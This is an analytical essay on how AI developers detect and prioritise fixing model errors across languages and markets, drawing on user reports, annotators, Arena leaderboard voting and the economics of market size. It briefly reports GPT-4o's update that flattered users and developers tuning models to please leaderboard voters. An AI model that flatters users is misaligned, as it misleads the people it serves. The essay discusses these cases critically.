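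The pattern is what we would expect if poor answers drive people to English, but other explanations fit too. Early users of a chatbot are probably better educated than others in their country and more likely to know English. Many use it for schoolwork, which African schools often set in English. Low-scoring languages also differ from the rest in their speakers' wealth and in how much people write in them online. Models have improved since 2024, so the threshold of 65 may no longer hold. Daepp and Slaughter suggest a better test would be whether people start using their own language more after a company releases a model that handles it better.

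Language may also keep people from using AI at all. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) compared 147 countries and economies using Microsoft's estimates of the share of working-age people who use AI. In 2025, that share was 9.9% where a low-resource language (one with little digital text) predominates and 21.3% elsewhere. Adjusting for income per head, electricity, internet access and age reduced the gap to 2.1 percentage points. By this estimate, adoption in the low-resource-language countries would have been about 12% instead of 10%, or a fifth higher, if their main languages had more digital text. The 95% confidence interval for that relative increase is 4% to 38%.

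Misra and colleagues conclude that language is an independent barrier to adoption, which is plausible, but their evidence is not strong enough to prove it. Two of the four statistical methods they tried gave intervals that include zero. After weighting, the comparison countries carried only as much statistical information as about 21 equally weighted ones. The team did not control for education, which affects both adoption and the languages people can use. They also assigned each country a single main language, and classified Benin and Chad as high-resource but Côte d'Ivoire as low-resource, although French is an official language in all three. If language does hold back adoption, the invented example overstated group B's interactions by giving it as many as group A.

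### How long two companies took to notice

Companies can find faults quickly when many users notice them at once. The time this takes can vary a lot, as OpenAI's flattering update to GPT‑4o and Anthropic's problems with Claude show. The companies don't always say when they first recognised a fault, so the table gives the time to the first fix, which is the longest that recognising it could have taken.

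| Fault | Began | First fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4o flatters users | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 3 |
| Bug in Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Bug in Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 | 26 August 2025 | 5 September 2025 | 10 |
| Claude Code reasons less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Code loses track of its reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
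| Instruction to be brief harms Claude Code's work | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

The GPT‑4o case is a reason to be wary of user ratings. OpenAI believes that the new score based on them, together with the update's other changes, weakened the main score, which had been keeping flattery in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. People may like flattery in a single answer but object to it over many conversations. OpenAI also planned to let interested users try some new versions early and comment directly. Those volunteers would probably be frequent users, like the people who already rate answers.

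Claude's faults were harder to identify. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the longer of the two bugs that summer affected a small percentage of requests to one model. Detailed reports from users helped the company isolate both bugs. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's later explanation that its tests had missed the problems users described. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. A user who complained therefore alerted the engineers and gave them a conversation they could examine.

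The following spring, programmers said Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces their complaints to three changes, which affected different users at different times. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first could not distinguish the reports from normal variation, and neither its staff's use nor its tests reproduced the problems.

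In the first change, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. Users could raise it again, but most kept the new default, even after the company made the setting more prominent. Anthropic restored the old default because users said they were dissatisfied. If it had looked only at how they used the setting, it might have concluded that they were content.

The second fault began only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for staff to reproduce. Anthropic found the third fault much sooner because it was already investigating. Staff removed lines from Claude Code's standing instructions to see what each one did, and a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop in performance. So the people who complained in March probably also helped get a fault introduced in April fixed sooner.

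Anthropic credits the repairs to users who sent feedback from within Claude Code or posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users said they had cancelled subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it acted faster for those who paid more, and the company reset usage limits for every subscriber when it published its findings. Still, a company can notice a programmer who writes up a reproducible fault, or an executive whose complaint reaches the press, much more easily than a parent with a free account.

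All six faults were also new, so users could compare the model with how it had behaved the week before. If a chatbot has always given the wrong dose in Hausa, users have no better earlier behavior to compare it with, so they won't complain that it has got worse.

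## Who judges the answers: hired annotators and public voters

A company can look for faults without waiting for users to complain, by hiring annotators or by studying how volunteers vote when they compare models on public websites. Either group could catch a fault that has always been there, such as the wrong dose in Hausa, but only if it includes people who can read the answer and know what it should say.

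### Hired annotators apply the developer's standards

OpenAI reported in 2022 that about 40 contractors had written and compared answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Among the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, the largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, followed by Americans. This workforce was small and predated ChatGPT, so the figures don't show who does the work now.

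OpenAI picked the contractors who judged InstructGPT's answers partly by how closely their judgements matched those of its own researchers, and then gave them written instructions. So even in 2022, their ratings were not evidence that the model was learning Filipino or Bangladeshi preferences. OpenAI told the contractors to prioritise helpfulness to the user when it collected training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when it evaluated the finished models. A contractor could therefore mark down an answer in the evaluation that they would have preferred during training.

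Data labelling often relies on technology companies' narrow specifications of which answers are preferable, as Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) point out in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Suppose the guidelines favour medical answers that send the reader to a doctor. An annotator in the rural Philippines may think this advice is useless to someone a day's journey from a clinic, but will probably choose that answer anyway to keep the job. So annotators who earn far less than a model's customers can still teach it to behave as the developer thinks those customers want. Annotators' backgrounds matter more for which errors they can catch, because no guideline will help someone who can't read Hausa spot a wrong dose in a Hausa answer.

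*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Meta's researchers, describes Community Alignment, a public dataset of people's choices between model answers. Its 3,603 annotators came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They found the work through a data-labelling platform and earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. All of them went through training first, and the team tested whether they were paying attention and had people audit the reasons they wrote for their choices. About two-thirds of the 233,319 comparisons are in languages other than English, including Hindi. Meta released the data for research, so it doesn't show who judges answers for the company's commercial models.

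Academic studies can pay much less; Kirk and colleagues, for example, paid £9 an hour. But at rates like those Meta's team paid, a company has a reason to hire annotators mainly for the subjects and languages where it expects a return.

### One contributor and 117 Colombian towns

When few people judge, each has a lot of influence. Zhang and colleagues compare their dataset, Community Alignment, with older ones. One of these, published by Anthropic in 2022, has 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, or nearly 1,500 each. The average in Community Alignment is about 65 per annotator.

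A single contributor can also shape a test. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024 to measure how often models get facts right. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) found that 128 of the questions are about Colombia, and they traced 117 of these, all asking when a town was founded, to one contributor. Those 117 questions make up 2.70% of the test, so a model could gain up to 2.7 percentage points by learning only the founding dates of Colombian towns.

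Nearly all the questions about Colombia ask for the same kind of fact, so a tally by country would overstate how well the test covers it. Questions about the rest of the Global South make up only 5.41% of the test. Zahra and colleagues also scored every question for cultural narrowness, but their raters often disagreed, so the simple counts are more reliable. The Colombian towns are also an exception to the idea that topics get more attention when people will pay for them. They make up one question in 37 because one person wrote about them, not because anyone was likely to pay for better answers.

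### How far background changes judgements

Kirk and colleagues gave participants no guidelines on what makes a good answer, because they wanted to find out what people prefer without being told. For their dataset, PRISM, they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants chose their own topics, though the team asked them to discuss their values or something controversial in some conversations. They rated the answers on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect".

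The rankings of the 21 models varied by region. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. But random groups of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings, so some of the regional variation may be due to chance.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated one group choosing a model for everyone. They drew people at random from their American sample, picked the model those people rated highest, and checked how much the others liked it. When 100 white participants chose, the sample as a whole liked the chosen model slightly more on average than when a representative 100 did, but non-white participants liked it less. No single model could have pleased most people, since even the most popular had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice among the few they saw.

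PRISM probably understates the differences between countries. All its participants spoke English. More than 65% were white and more than 40% came from the United States or Britain, according to *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026).

Participants also disagreed much more about some qualities than others. On average, they rated the importance of a model being factual, fluent and helpful between 86 and 89 out of 100. The importance of a model reflecting their own values averaged 54, with scores spread widely across the scale. Background therefore probably has little effect on whether people want the right dose of malaria medicine, but more effect on whether they can recognise it and on what they want from an answer about religion or family.

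A person's country only roughly predicts those values. In a separate part of their study, Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey nationally representative samples, 15,000 people in total, from the same five countries as their dataset. Each person picked one of four answers to each of 20 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations. The team had prepared three of the answers to express different values, for instance by giving more weight to tradition or to individual choice. Preferences varied widely within every country.

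National differences show up when researchers combine many answers from each person. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple program on responses to an international values survey, and it could tell which of five countries a respondent came from 89% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

### Annotators can choose only from what they see

The models in Zhang and colleagues' study varied much less than the people. When the team gave 21 models the same requests in English, nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. That figure depends on how the team worded its answers and on an AI judge that classified the models' replies, but the models' lack of variety affects annotation in practice.

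Developers usually have a model write several answers to a request and ask annotators to pick the best. Zhang and colleagues found that, on average, only 15% of sets of four answers generated this way included one that expressed traditional values. When a set has none, an annotator who would have preferred such an answer has to pick a secular one, and the developer records a vote for it. Hiring people in more countries does little to correct this if they all see the same narrow range of answers.

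When the team asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values, the share of sets that included a traditional answer rose to 60%. The team then trained models on both kinds of sets, using the AI judge in place of annotators who held particular values. Models trained on the ordinary sets expressed those values better than the original model about half the time, no better than chance. Most of those trained on the varied sets did so 70% to 90% of the time.

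Agarwal and colleagues replaced the annotators with survey data. They took 100 people from each of 20 countries in the values survey and had language models turn their answers into about 500,000 examples, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. A small model trained on one country's examples gave replies closer to that country's values, as measured by a different survey. The team also paid evaluators $8 an hour to compare models, and those in India, Brazil and Japan found the trained model's replies more typical of their countries.

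The team had also trained models for Malaysia and Zimbabwe but could not check them with people there, because Prolific, the online platform it recruited from, had too few participants in either country. Kirk and colleagues also used Prolific for PRISM. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) used it to recruit 23,404 people to judge 28 models. That is more than fifteen times as many as in PRISM, but all of them were in Britain or the United States.

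Survey data could make a model's advice sound more Zimbabwean, but it won't reveal factual errors. A survey about the importance of family and work doesn't cover facts such as drug doses, and the examples are all in English.

### Who votes on Arena

Human judgement is expensive. In 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* cited an estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on preference data for its Llama 2 model. LMSYS, a research organisation, had just started a website where volunteers supplied such judgements for free. The site was first called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena, and is now called Arena.

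*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how voting works on Arena. A visitor types a request and receives answers from two unnamed models, then votes for one, calls a tie or rejects both. The models' names appear only after the vote. By 22 November 2026, Arena's main text leaderboard had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026).

Arena lets people who cannot afford a subscription help compare models. But its voters are people who have heard of the site and want to test models, and *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that voting is optional. In June 2026, Arena reported more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations across the site, or one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Some of those conversations were with a single model, so users had nothing to compare.

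English is heavily overrepresented in Arena conversations. Zahra and colleagues found that 76.3% of a sample of 600 were in English, compared with an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. The sample came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset from 2023, and Zahra and colleagues acknowledge that newer data would be better. The dataset also contains conversations rather than votes. Many people write to chatbots in English when it isn't their first language, so the share of conversations in English doesn't show how many visitors came from English-speaking countries.

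By mid-2025 the mix of languages was broader. LMArena (2025) counted more than 100 in a sample from that summer. English made up slightly more than half of the sample, still about twice its share of internet users, and the rest was spread thinly across the other languages.

Even French gets few votes. In December 2025, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) had 52,096 votes in French, about 1% of the 4.7 million shown in a copy of its overall table from the same month. With 178 models to rank, the margins of error were so wide that the top model in French could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 38th, while the overall leader could only have been 1st or 2nd. A company choosing between two good models could use the overall ranking, but the French ranking was of little help.

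Although French has many well-off speakers, LMArena had not attracted enough French votes. Public money brought in more through Compar:IA, a similar site that the French government backs. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses about 137,000 French votes from Compar:IA, not counting ties, which is more than twice LMArena's French total.

### How a leaderboard can steer developers

A high ranking on Arena is good publicity, so developers have a reason to please its voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million comparisons and found that some developers were testing many unreleased versions of a model on the site. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

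Testing many versions can raise a score through luck alone. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, but chance shifts their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest scorer would land about 20 points above its true score. In its reply, Arena put the actual effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and said that it disappears as new votes come in. Until then, 11 points can still matter, since that gap separated third place from tenth on the text leaderboard on 22 November 2026. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), updated in April, still allows developers to test several versions privately, but it treats a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

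If a developer releases whichever of its 27 versions Arena's voters liked best, everyone who uses that model gets something closer to those voters' tastes, even after new votes have corrected its score.

Developers can also learn from the conversations. Arena states in its 2026 policy that when it tests unreleased models, it shares conversation data with their developers to help them improve. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site. To measure how much such data helps, they trained a model on mixes with increasing shares of it. With 70% Arena data, the model won 49.9% of its comparisons on a test called ArenaHard, up from 23.5% with none.

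Arena fairly objects that the experiment doesn't show the model would do better with human voters, because ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed requests scored by an AI judge. But those requests resemble the ones Arena's visitors write, so the experiment does suggest that a developer with Arena's data can make its models better at handling such requests.

Arena and Singh and colleagues disagree less than they seem to about how much data goes to closed models, which outsiders can't download. Arena complained that Singh and colleagues had put the share of open models at 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. But the 8.8% covered only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues estimated that closed models received 61.4% of the data, which leaves 38.6% for all other models, close to Arena's figure.

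Both sides also have something at stake. Several of the study's authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. Arena earns its money by selling AI companies and other businesses detailed analyses based on its users' judgements, according to The Next Web (2026). By June 2026 those sales were running at $100 million a year. The voters pay nothing, and companies that can afford the analyses learn more from their votes than the public leaderboard shows.

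Llama 4 is the clearest example of a developer adapting a model to the voters. Willison quotes Arena's statement that Meta had entered a version customised "to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said on a podcast quoted by Willison that the released version ranked lower because it had no such tuning. He said Meta would judge its models mainly by how they performed in its own products, which would give more weight to the people who use those products.

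Arena's operators don't deny that the site can shape models. According to The Decoder, they said that if testing and data help models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This is a good argument for the kinds of request Arena's voters often make, in languages they often use, but it is much weaker for someone asking about malaria in Hausa.

Votes are also a poor way to find factual errors. *What Wins a Vote?* stresses that such rankings measure preference and do not directly measure accuracy, and it finds that votes are associated with formatting, length and style. These features tend to occur together, so it is hard to say how much each one matters. In PRISM, people rated longer answers somewhat higher and refusals lower, but all the style features the team measured explained only 6% of the variation in ratings, so voters are clearly responding to more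 than presentation. But a parent choosing between two answers that give different doses in equally fluent Hausa would have little besides presentation to judge by.

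## How companies decide which errors are worth fixing

When a company learns of an error from users, annotators or votes, it still has to decide whether to pay for a correction. A company that cared only about profit would fix the error whenever

people affected × change in the chance of winning or keeping each × yearly margin per person > cost of the fix

The margin is the money a customer brings in over a year minus the cost of serving them. If managers judge teams by subscriptions and revenue, the teams will tend to choose between bugs as if they had calculated this margin, though engineers probably never do.

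### A $500,000 repair

Suppose a company finds two errors that would each cost $500,000 to fix. Error X spoils spreadsheet formulas for 200,000 professionals, who each bring in a margin of $200 a year. Error Y gives 5 million farmers the wrong amount of fertiliser, and each farmer brings in $3. Fixing either error would make the company two percentage points more likely to win or keep each affected person.

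| | Error X (spreadsheets) | Error Y (fertiliser) |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 200,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Change in the chance of winning or keeping each | 2% | 2% |
| Customers won or kept | 4,000 | 100,000 |
| Yearly margin per person | $200 | $3 |
| Yearly value of the fix | $800,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost of the fix | $500,000 | $500,000 |

The company fixes only the spreadsheet error, although the fertiliser error affects 25 times as many people. Fixing the fertiliser error would cost $500,000, or 10 cents per farmer. If each farmer would pay 20 cents for the fix, it would be worth $1 million to them, but the company would gain only $300,000 from it.

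The result depends on how far ahead the company looks. It pays for the fix once but earns the margin every year the fix lasts, so over two years the fertiliser fix would bring in $600,000 and pay for itself. But a company can't count on two years of margin if it replaces its models every few months and each new model may have the error again.

The formula doesn't measure harm directly. A wrong answer costs the company money only if it drives someone away, and a parent who never connects a child's illness with a chatbot's advice has no reason to leave. The middle term for such an error is close to zero, however many children it affects. Companies have other reasons to fix dangerous errors, including outside pressure and their staff's sense of duty, but those reasons have to make up for the revenue that the fix won't bring in.

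The example also assumes that both repairs cost the same. A fix in Hausa may well cost more than the same fix in English, because the company has to find people who can write and check answers in Hausa.

### Drug companies and the size of the market

Economists studied this kind of choice long before chatbots existed. It is hard to show that companies put more effort into bigger markets, because a better product also attracts more customers. Acemoglu and Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), avoided this problem by studying the ageing of the American baby boomers. As that generation grew older, the market shifted from drugs that young people take to drugs that middle-aged people take, whatever the drug companies did.

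They compared these changes with the drugs that US regulators approved between 1970 and 2000. When the potential market for a class of drugs grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs in it rose by about 4%. "Potential market" here reflects only the number and incomes of people in each age group. Other data suggested that actual spending also rises by about 4% when the potential market grows by 1%, so new drugs increased roughly in line with spending.

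Their model gives the rate at which new drugs appear for a group of patients:

new drugs = research productivity × profit share × group's total income − interest rate

Research productivity is the rate of discovery per dollar spent, and the profit share is the fraction of the group's income that becomes profit for the firm with the best drug. Only the group's total income matters, so a million patients with $50,000 each attract as much research as 25 million with $2,000 each. The farmers in the example lose out because together they bring in $15 million a year, compared with $40 million from the professionals. If AI companies behaved this way, they would give Hindi much higher priority than Maltese.

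When the right-hand side falls below zero, nobody does research for that group. Acemoglu and Linn connect their results to the economist Michael Kremer's argument that companies do too little research on malaria because most people who catch it can't pay much for a cure.

The evidence is weaker than the headline figure suggests. When Acemoglu and Linn allowed each of 16 broad drug classes to follow its own trend, their estimates stayed similar but mostly lost statistical significance. They also warn that one industry may not represent others. In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues measured the market by what patients, insurers and governments were willing to spend. They found that a 1% larger market brought only about 0.25% more new drugs. If that held for markets of all sizes, a market ten times as large would get less than twice as many new drugs.

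Market size may also matter less for basic research. *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, by Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, covers the decade after Medicare Part D began subsidising prescription drugs for older Americans, and finds no causal link between market size and biomedical research. Acemoglu and Linn likewise found no significant link between US market size and drug patents. If AI resembles medicine here, revenue would affect which known faults a company fixes more than it affects research into, say, why models state guesses with confidence.

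A new heart drug does nothing for someone with malaria, but an AI company can give a corrected model to all its users at almost no extra cost. If American hospitals paid for better answers about doses, parents in Kano might benefit too, provided the improvement carried over into Hausa. Drug development is also slower. It typically takes 10 to 15 years to reach approval, and the developer then has up to 14 years of patent protection to recover its money. An AI company can sometimes fix a fault in days, but it may have only months to profit from the fix.

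### The customer who might leave

The middle term of the repair rule, the change in the chance of winning or keeping someone, gives influence to undecided people. The economist Michael Spence analysed a related problem in 1975. A monopolist can tell from its sales how much customers on the verge of not buying value better quality, but not how much it is worth to customers who would have bought anyway.

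Suppose 1,000 people subscribe to a chatbot for $20 a month. Of these, 900 would pay up to $21, and the other 100 would cancel if the price rose at all. Correcting the chatbot's legal citations would be worth $1 a month to each of the 900 and nothing to the others. The correction would create $900 of value a month, but the company couldn't collect any of it by raising the price. At $22, the most the 900 would then pay, the other 100 would leave and monthly revenue would fall from $20,000 to $19,800.

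The company could instead speed up slow replies, which would be worth 50 cents a month to each of its 1,000 subscribers. It could then charge everyone $20.50 and collect the full $500. So the company speeds up the replies, although correcting the citations would do its customers more good.

A wealthy, loyal subscriber may wait a long time for a fix, while a less wealthy customer who is about to switch to a competitor gets one quickly. People who depend on a chatbot because they have no doctor nearby are also in a weak position, since they are likely to keep using it despite its mistakes.

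A company can also keep wavering customers by charging them less. Kanchwala reports that OpenAI offered some Indians who tried to cancel ChatGPT Go a price of ₹99 a month for three months, instead of ₹399. OpenAI hasn't said whether the offer was a deliberate attempt to retain them, a test or a regional promotion. Such a discount costs the company at most ₹900 per customer and doesn't require it to fix any errors.

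Spence's theory fits AI companies only loosely, because they compete with one another and sell free, cheap and expensive plans alongside business contracts. A large customer can tell its account manager what a repair is worth, and customers who pay by the token reveal something about how much they value the model by how much they use it. Even so, a company may run the same model for people who pay very different amounts. Sibly (2007) studies a monopolist in that position, which must supply the same quality to every type of customer for reasons of cost or politics, and works out how much each type influences the quality it chooses.

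### Tastes that few neighbours share

Some people get less from a market because few others want what they want. In *Preference Externalities*, Waldfogel (1999) gives the example of someone in Fargo, North Dakota, who would like Afghan food. A restaurant has fixed costs, so one will open only if enough other people in Fargo want Afghan food too, even if nobody there dislikes Afghans.

Waldfogel tested the idea on 246 American radio markets, where black and white listeners preferred very different stations. Markets had about seven more stations aimed at black listeners for each additional million black residents, and slightly fewer for each additional million white residents. The share of black residents listening to the radio also rose with the black population but not with the white population.

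Listening figures alone would have hidden much of this. In markets with no station aimed at black listeners, 17.3% of black residents were listening at a typical moment, compared with 18.3% in markets with four or more. But in the markets with four or more, only a third of black listeners chose stations aimed at white audiences. In markets without such stations, most black listeners were presumably settling for what was on. Similarly, heavy use of a chatbot in English in Kano doesn't show that people there prefer to write in English.

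People can also lose a product when other customers switch to one they prefer. In a simplified version of Waldfogel's example, a fruit shop needs ten customers to survive. Five people in a town eat only apples, and five prefer bananas but will eat apples, so an apple shop opens. Then five people who eat only bananas move in. A banana shop can now attract ten customers, so one opens, the apple shop closes, and the people who eat only apples have nothing to buy. Hausa speakers who know no English could lose out in the same way. Their bilingual neighbours help make a Hausa service worth improving, but may move to the English service if it gets better first.

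Whether neglecting a small group's errors is wasteful depends on whether fixing them is worth more than it costs. Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014), in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, caution that having fewer choices is not enough to show a market bias against minorities, since extra variety for a small group can cost more than it is worth. In the invented example, neglect was wasteful because the farmers valued the repair at twice its cost.

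A radio station in 1997 served one city, and Waldfogel expected the internet to help people with unusual tastes by letting them share a station with similar listeners across the country. Chatbots are sold across borders, so a Hausa speaker in Kano now belongs to the same potential market as Hausa speakers in Niger and London. This helps scattered groups much more than poor ones, because adding millions of people at a few cents each may still not cover the cost of a repair.

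### Spending on India before it pays

Companies often spend money on customers long before they earn any from them, which is the strongest reason to doubt that purchasing power decides which errors they fix. They may want to grow before a competitor does, to learn from how people use the product, or to be known for serving everyone. OpenAI's work in India seems to reflect all three motives.

In August 2025, just before GPT‑5's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the newspaper Mint that India would soon become the company's largest market. Das, who reported the interview, wrote that the new model had improved support for 12 Indian languages. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Go in India the same month, before selling it anywhere else. From November, it offered a free year of the plan there, which would ordinarily have cost ₹4,788, or less than $60. Business Today reported that Google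 and Perplexity also made free offers, so OpenAI may have been defending its position as well as expanding it.

OpenAI also expected to learn from Indian users. In December 2025 Srinivas Narayanan, its chief technology officer for business applications, said India would supply a significant share of global "usage cues" over the following year, according to Mint's *India to define how AI works in real world* (2025). OpenAI may train on free users' conversations by default, so wanting to learn from users can give it a reason to study the errors they encounter even if they never pay.

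Indian usage has already influenced what OpenAI builds, according to Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026). Raji, who runs technology for OpenAI's applications, said the company was exploring a distinct version of its products for India, focused on voice, Android phones and places with unreliable connections. It was also studying conversations that switch between Hindi and English. Its latest voice model understands such speech better and has new Hindi voices.

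Raji said OpenAI would extend voice to India's major languages, starting with the most widely used, and that the pace would depend on the available training data. That order makes sense for a company seeking growth, and it puts the smallest languages last. The remark about data also suggests that a lack of it can delay even a company willing to spend. OpenAI's India head, Prabhjeet Singh, has named Hindi and the regional languages as the company's real focus there. 杨 reports that he also said attracting the next group of users would depend on language and ease of use, so he evidently sees language errors as a commercial problem.

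The most concrete step towards finding those errors is IndQA, a test of how well models understand Indian culture and everyday life. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes 2,278 questions by 261 Indian experts, on subjects such as food, law, literature and religion. For each question, the experts wrote an ideal answer and a list of criteria for what a good answer should include or avoid, with more points for the important ones. A model checks each answer against the list, and the score is the share of available points it earns.

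The experts wrote the questions directly in Indian languages instead of translating an English test, so IndQA can reveal errors that a translated test would miss. OpenAI tried each question on its strongest models at the time and kept only the questions that most of those models failed. This leaves room to measure progress, but makes comparisons with other companies' models unfair to OpenAI. The questions also differ from one language to another, so the scores can't be used to rank languages.

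OpenAI said India was an obvious place to start because about a billion people there don't use English as their main language and it was ChatGPT's second-largest market. The test's 12 languages include English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The other ten are among India's 22 official languages, but the test leaves out others, including Urdu, Assamese and Santali. Medicine isn't one of the test's ten subjects, so it might not catch a wrong dose.

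India shows that a country with low income per head can still be a priority for OpenAI. OpenAI may still be considering purchasing power, though, because India has a huge total market and some very large business customers. OpenAI (2026) announced in February that the Tata Group planned to give its employees ChatGPT Enterprise, starting with hundreds of thousands at its technology company TCS. OpenAI also agreed to become the first customer of a TCS data-centre business. OpenAI may recover some of the money it spends on Indian languages through contracts like these, even if few individuals subscribe.

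A company that fixes errors in order to grow can also be applying the same repair rule over a longer period. Suppose the company in the invented example expects its yearly margin on each farmer to rise from $3 to $9 in the second year. Fixing the fertiliser error would then bring in $1.2 million over two years and easily cover its cost. This reasoning favours groups that a company hopes to earn money from later. It works well for 1.4 billion people in a growing economy but poorly for speakers of a small language who are likely to stay poor.

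### Advertising to people who don't pay

In August 2026, OpenAI introduced advertisements below ChatGPT's answers on its Free and Go plans in India, according to IBTimes India. OpenAI therefore loses some revenue if bad answers drive away a person who never subscribes.

How much a company loses depends on what advertisers will pay, and they usually pay more to reach people who can spend more. In the second quarter of 2021, nearly half of Facebook's $29 billion revenue came from the United States and Canada, according to The Logic. Only about 10% of its daily users were in the United States, according to Ranking Digital Rights (2021), and Canada would add little to that. An average user in those two countries therefore brought in about eight times as much revenue as an average user elsewhere. The gap with poor countries must have been wider, because "elsewhere" included Western Europe.

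Suppose advertising adds $2.50 a year to the margin on each of the 5 million farmers, raising it to $5.50. The repair would then be worth $550,000, just above its cost. If advertising earned eight times as much from each free user in a rich country, or $20 a year, an error that affects 5 million of them and costs the same to repair would be worth $2 million to fix. A company that can hire enough engineers for every profitable repair would now fix the farmers' error. If it has engineers for only one repair, it would still fix the richer users' error instead.

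The order in which OpenAI introduced advertising is partly consistent with this. Ads began in the United States in February, and revenue there reached a rate of $100 million a year within six weeks. India, the company's second-largest market by users, got ads months later, after Canada, Japan and 31 European countries. But Brazil and Mexico got them before Germany and France, so wealth alone doesn't explain the order, and European regulation may have affected it.

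Advertising also gives OpenAI little direct reason to fix medical errors. The company doesn't show advertisements beside answers about health, mental health or politics. This protects users from being sold things when they are vulnerable, but it also means OpenAI earns no advertising revenue from a question about malaria. OpenAI loses advertising revenue over a wrong dose only if the parent notices and stops using ChatGPT for other things too.

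### What Facebook did outside the United States

Facebook had served people in poor countries for free for years by 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed thousands of pages of its internal documents. Removing harmful posts differs from correcting a model, but both require a company to decide how much to spend on languages and countries that bring in little money.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that, according to one 2020 summary, 84% of Facebook's effort against misinformation went to the United States and 16% to the rest of the world. Ranking Digital Rights puts the American share at 87% of the budget for this work. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021) cites a report in The Atlantic that 13% of staff hours went to the rest of the world, where 90% of users lived. The 87% and 13% figures add up to 100%, so they probably describe the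 same finding and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

The United States had a tenth of the users but received 84% to 87% of the effort, roughly 50 to 60 times as much per user as everywhere else. Its users brought in only about eight times as much revenue each. The Logic concludes that "moderation follows the money, not the population", but the difference in revenue is too small to explain the whole gap. The United States also held a presidential election in 2020, and Facebook's headquarters, many of its critics and the politicians most able to regulate it were all there.

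When Facebook planned how to protect elections, a large population and the risk of serious trouble could evidently outweigh income. According to Platformer's *The tier list*, the company put Brazil, India and the United States in its highest category and monitored the network continuously from "war rooms". Germany and Italy were one level lower, although their users were surely worth more to advertisers than India's.

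Facebook made India a priority and assigned teams to its elections, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Indian users lacked important safeguards common in English-speaking countries. OpenAI's promises about Hindi need the same check, because a company can sincerely call a market important and still give users there a worse product.

Neglect also made errors harder to report. CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed* describes a January 2021 research note which found that Facebook had translated only a few of its categories for reporting hate speech into Pashto, one of Afghanistan's main languages. Afghans might therefore have had to report posts in a language they couldn't read. If few of them filed reports, the problem would have looked smaller than it was.

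Facebook faced obstacles besides money. The National Endowment for Democracy notes that managers were slow to expand the company's Arabic teams, and that hiring problems and differences between dialects also hampered the work. Facebook responded to the criticism by saying that it had made progress and had native speakers reviewing content in more than 70 languages. This is consistent with the spending figures, since a company can employ reviewers in 70 languages and still give most of them very little time and support.

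## What happens to small groups when feedback is combined

Companies usually train one model on feedback from many people. When those people disagree about which answer is better, training has to combine their judgements into a single score, which may not reflect a small group's judgement at all.

### How votes become a score

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical rule from 1952 that links the scores of two answers to the chance that a rater picks one over the other:

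chance of picking answer 1 = e^(score 1) ÷ (e^(score 1) + e^(score 2))

The constant e is about 2.718. If two answers have equal scores, raters should pick each of them half the time. During training, the reward model adjusts its scores until they fit the votes as well as possible. With plenty of votes on one pair of answers, the gap between the scores settles at

score 1 − score 2 = ln(share picking answer 1 ÷ share picking answer 2)

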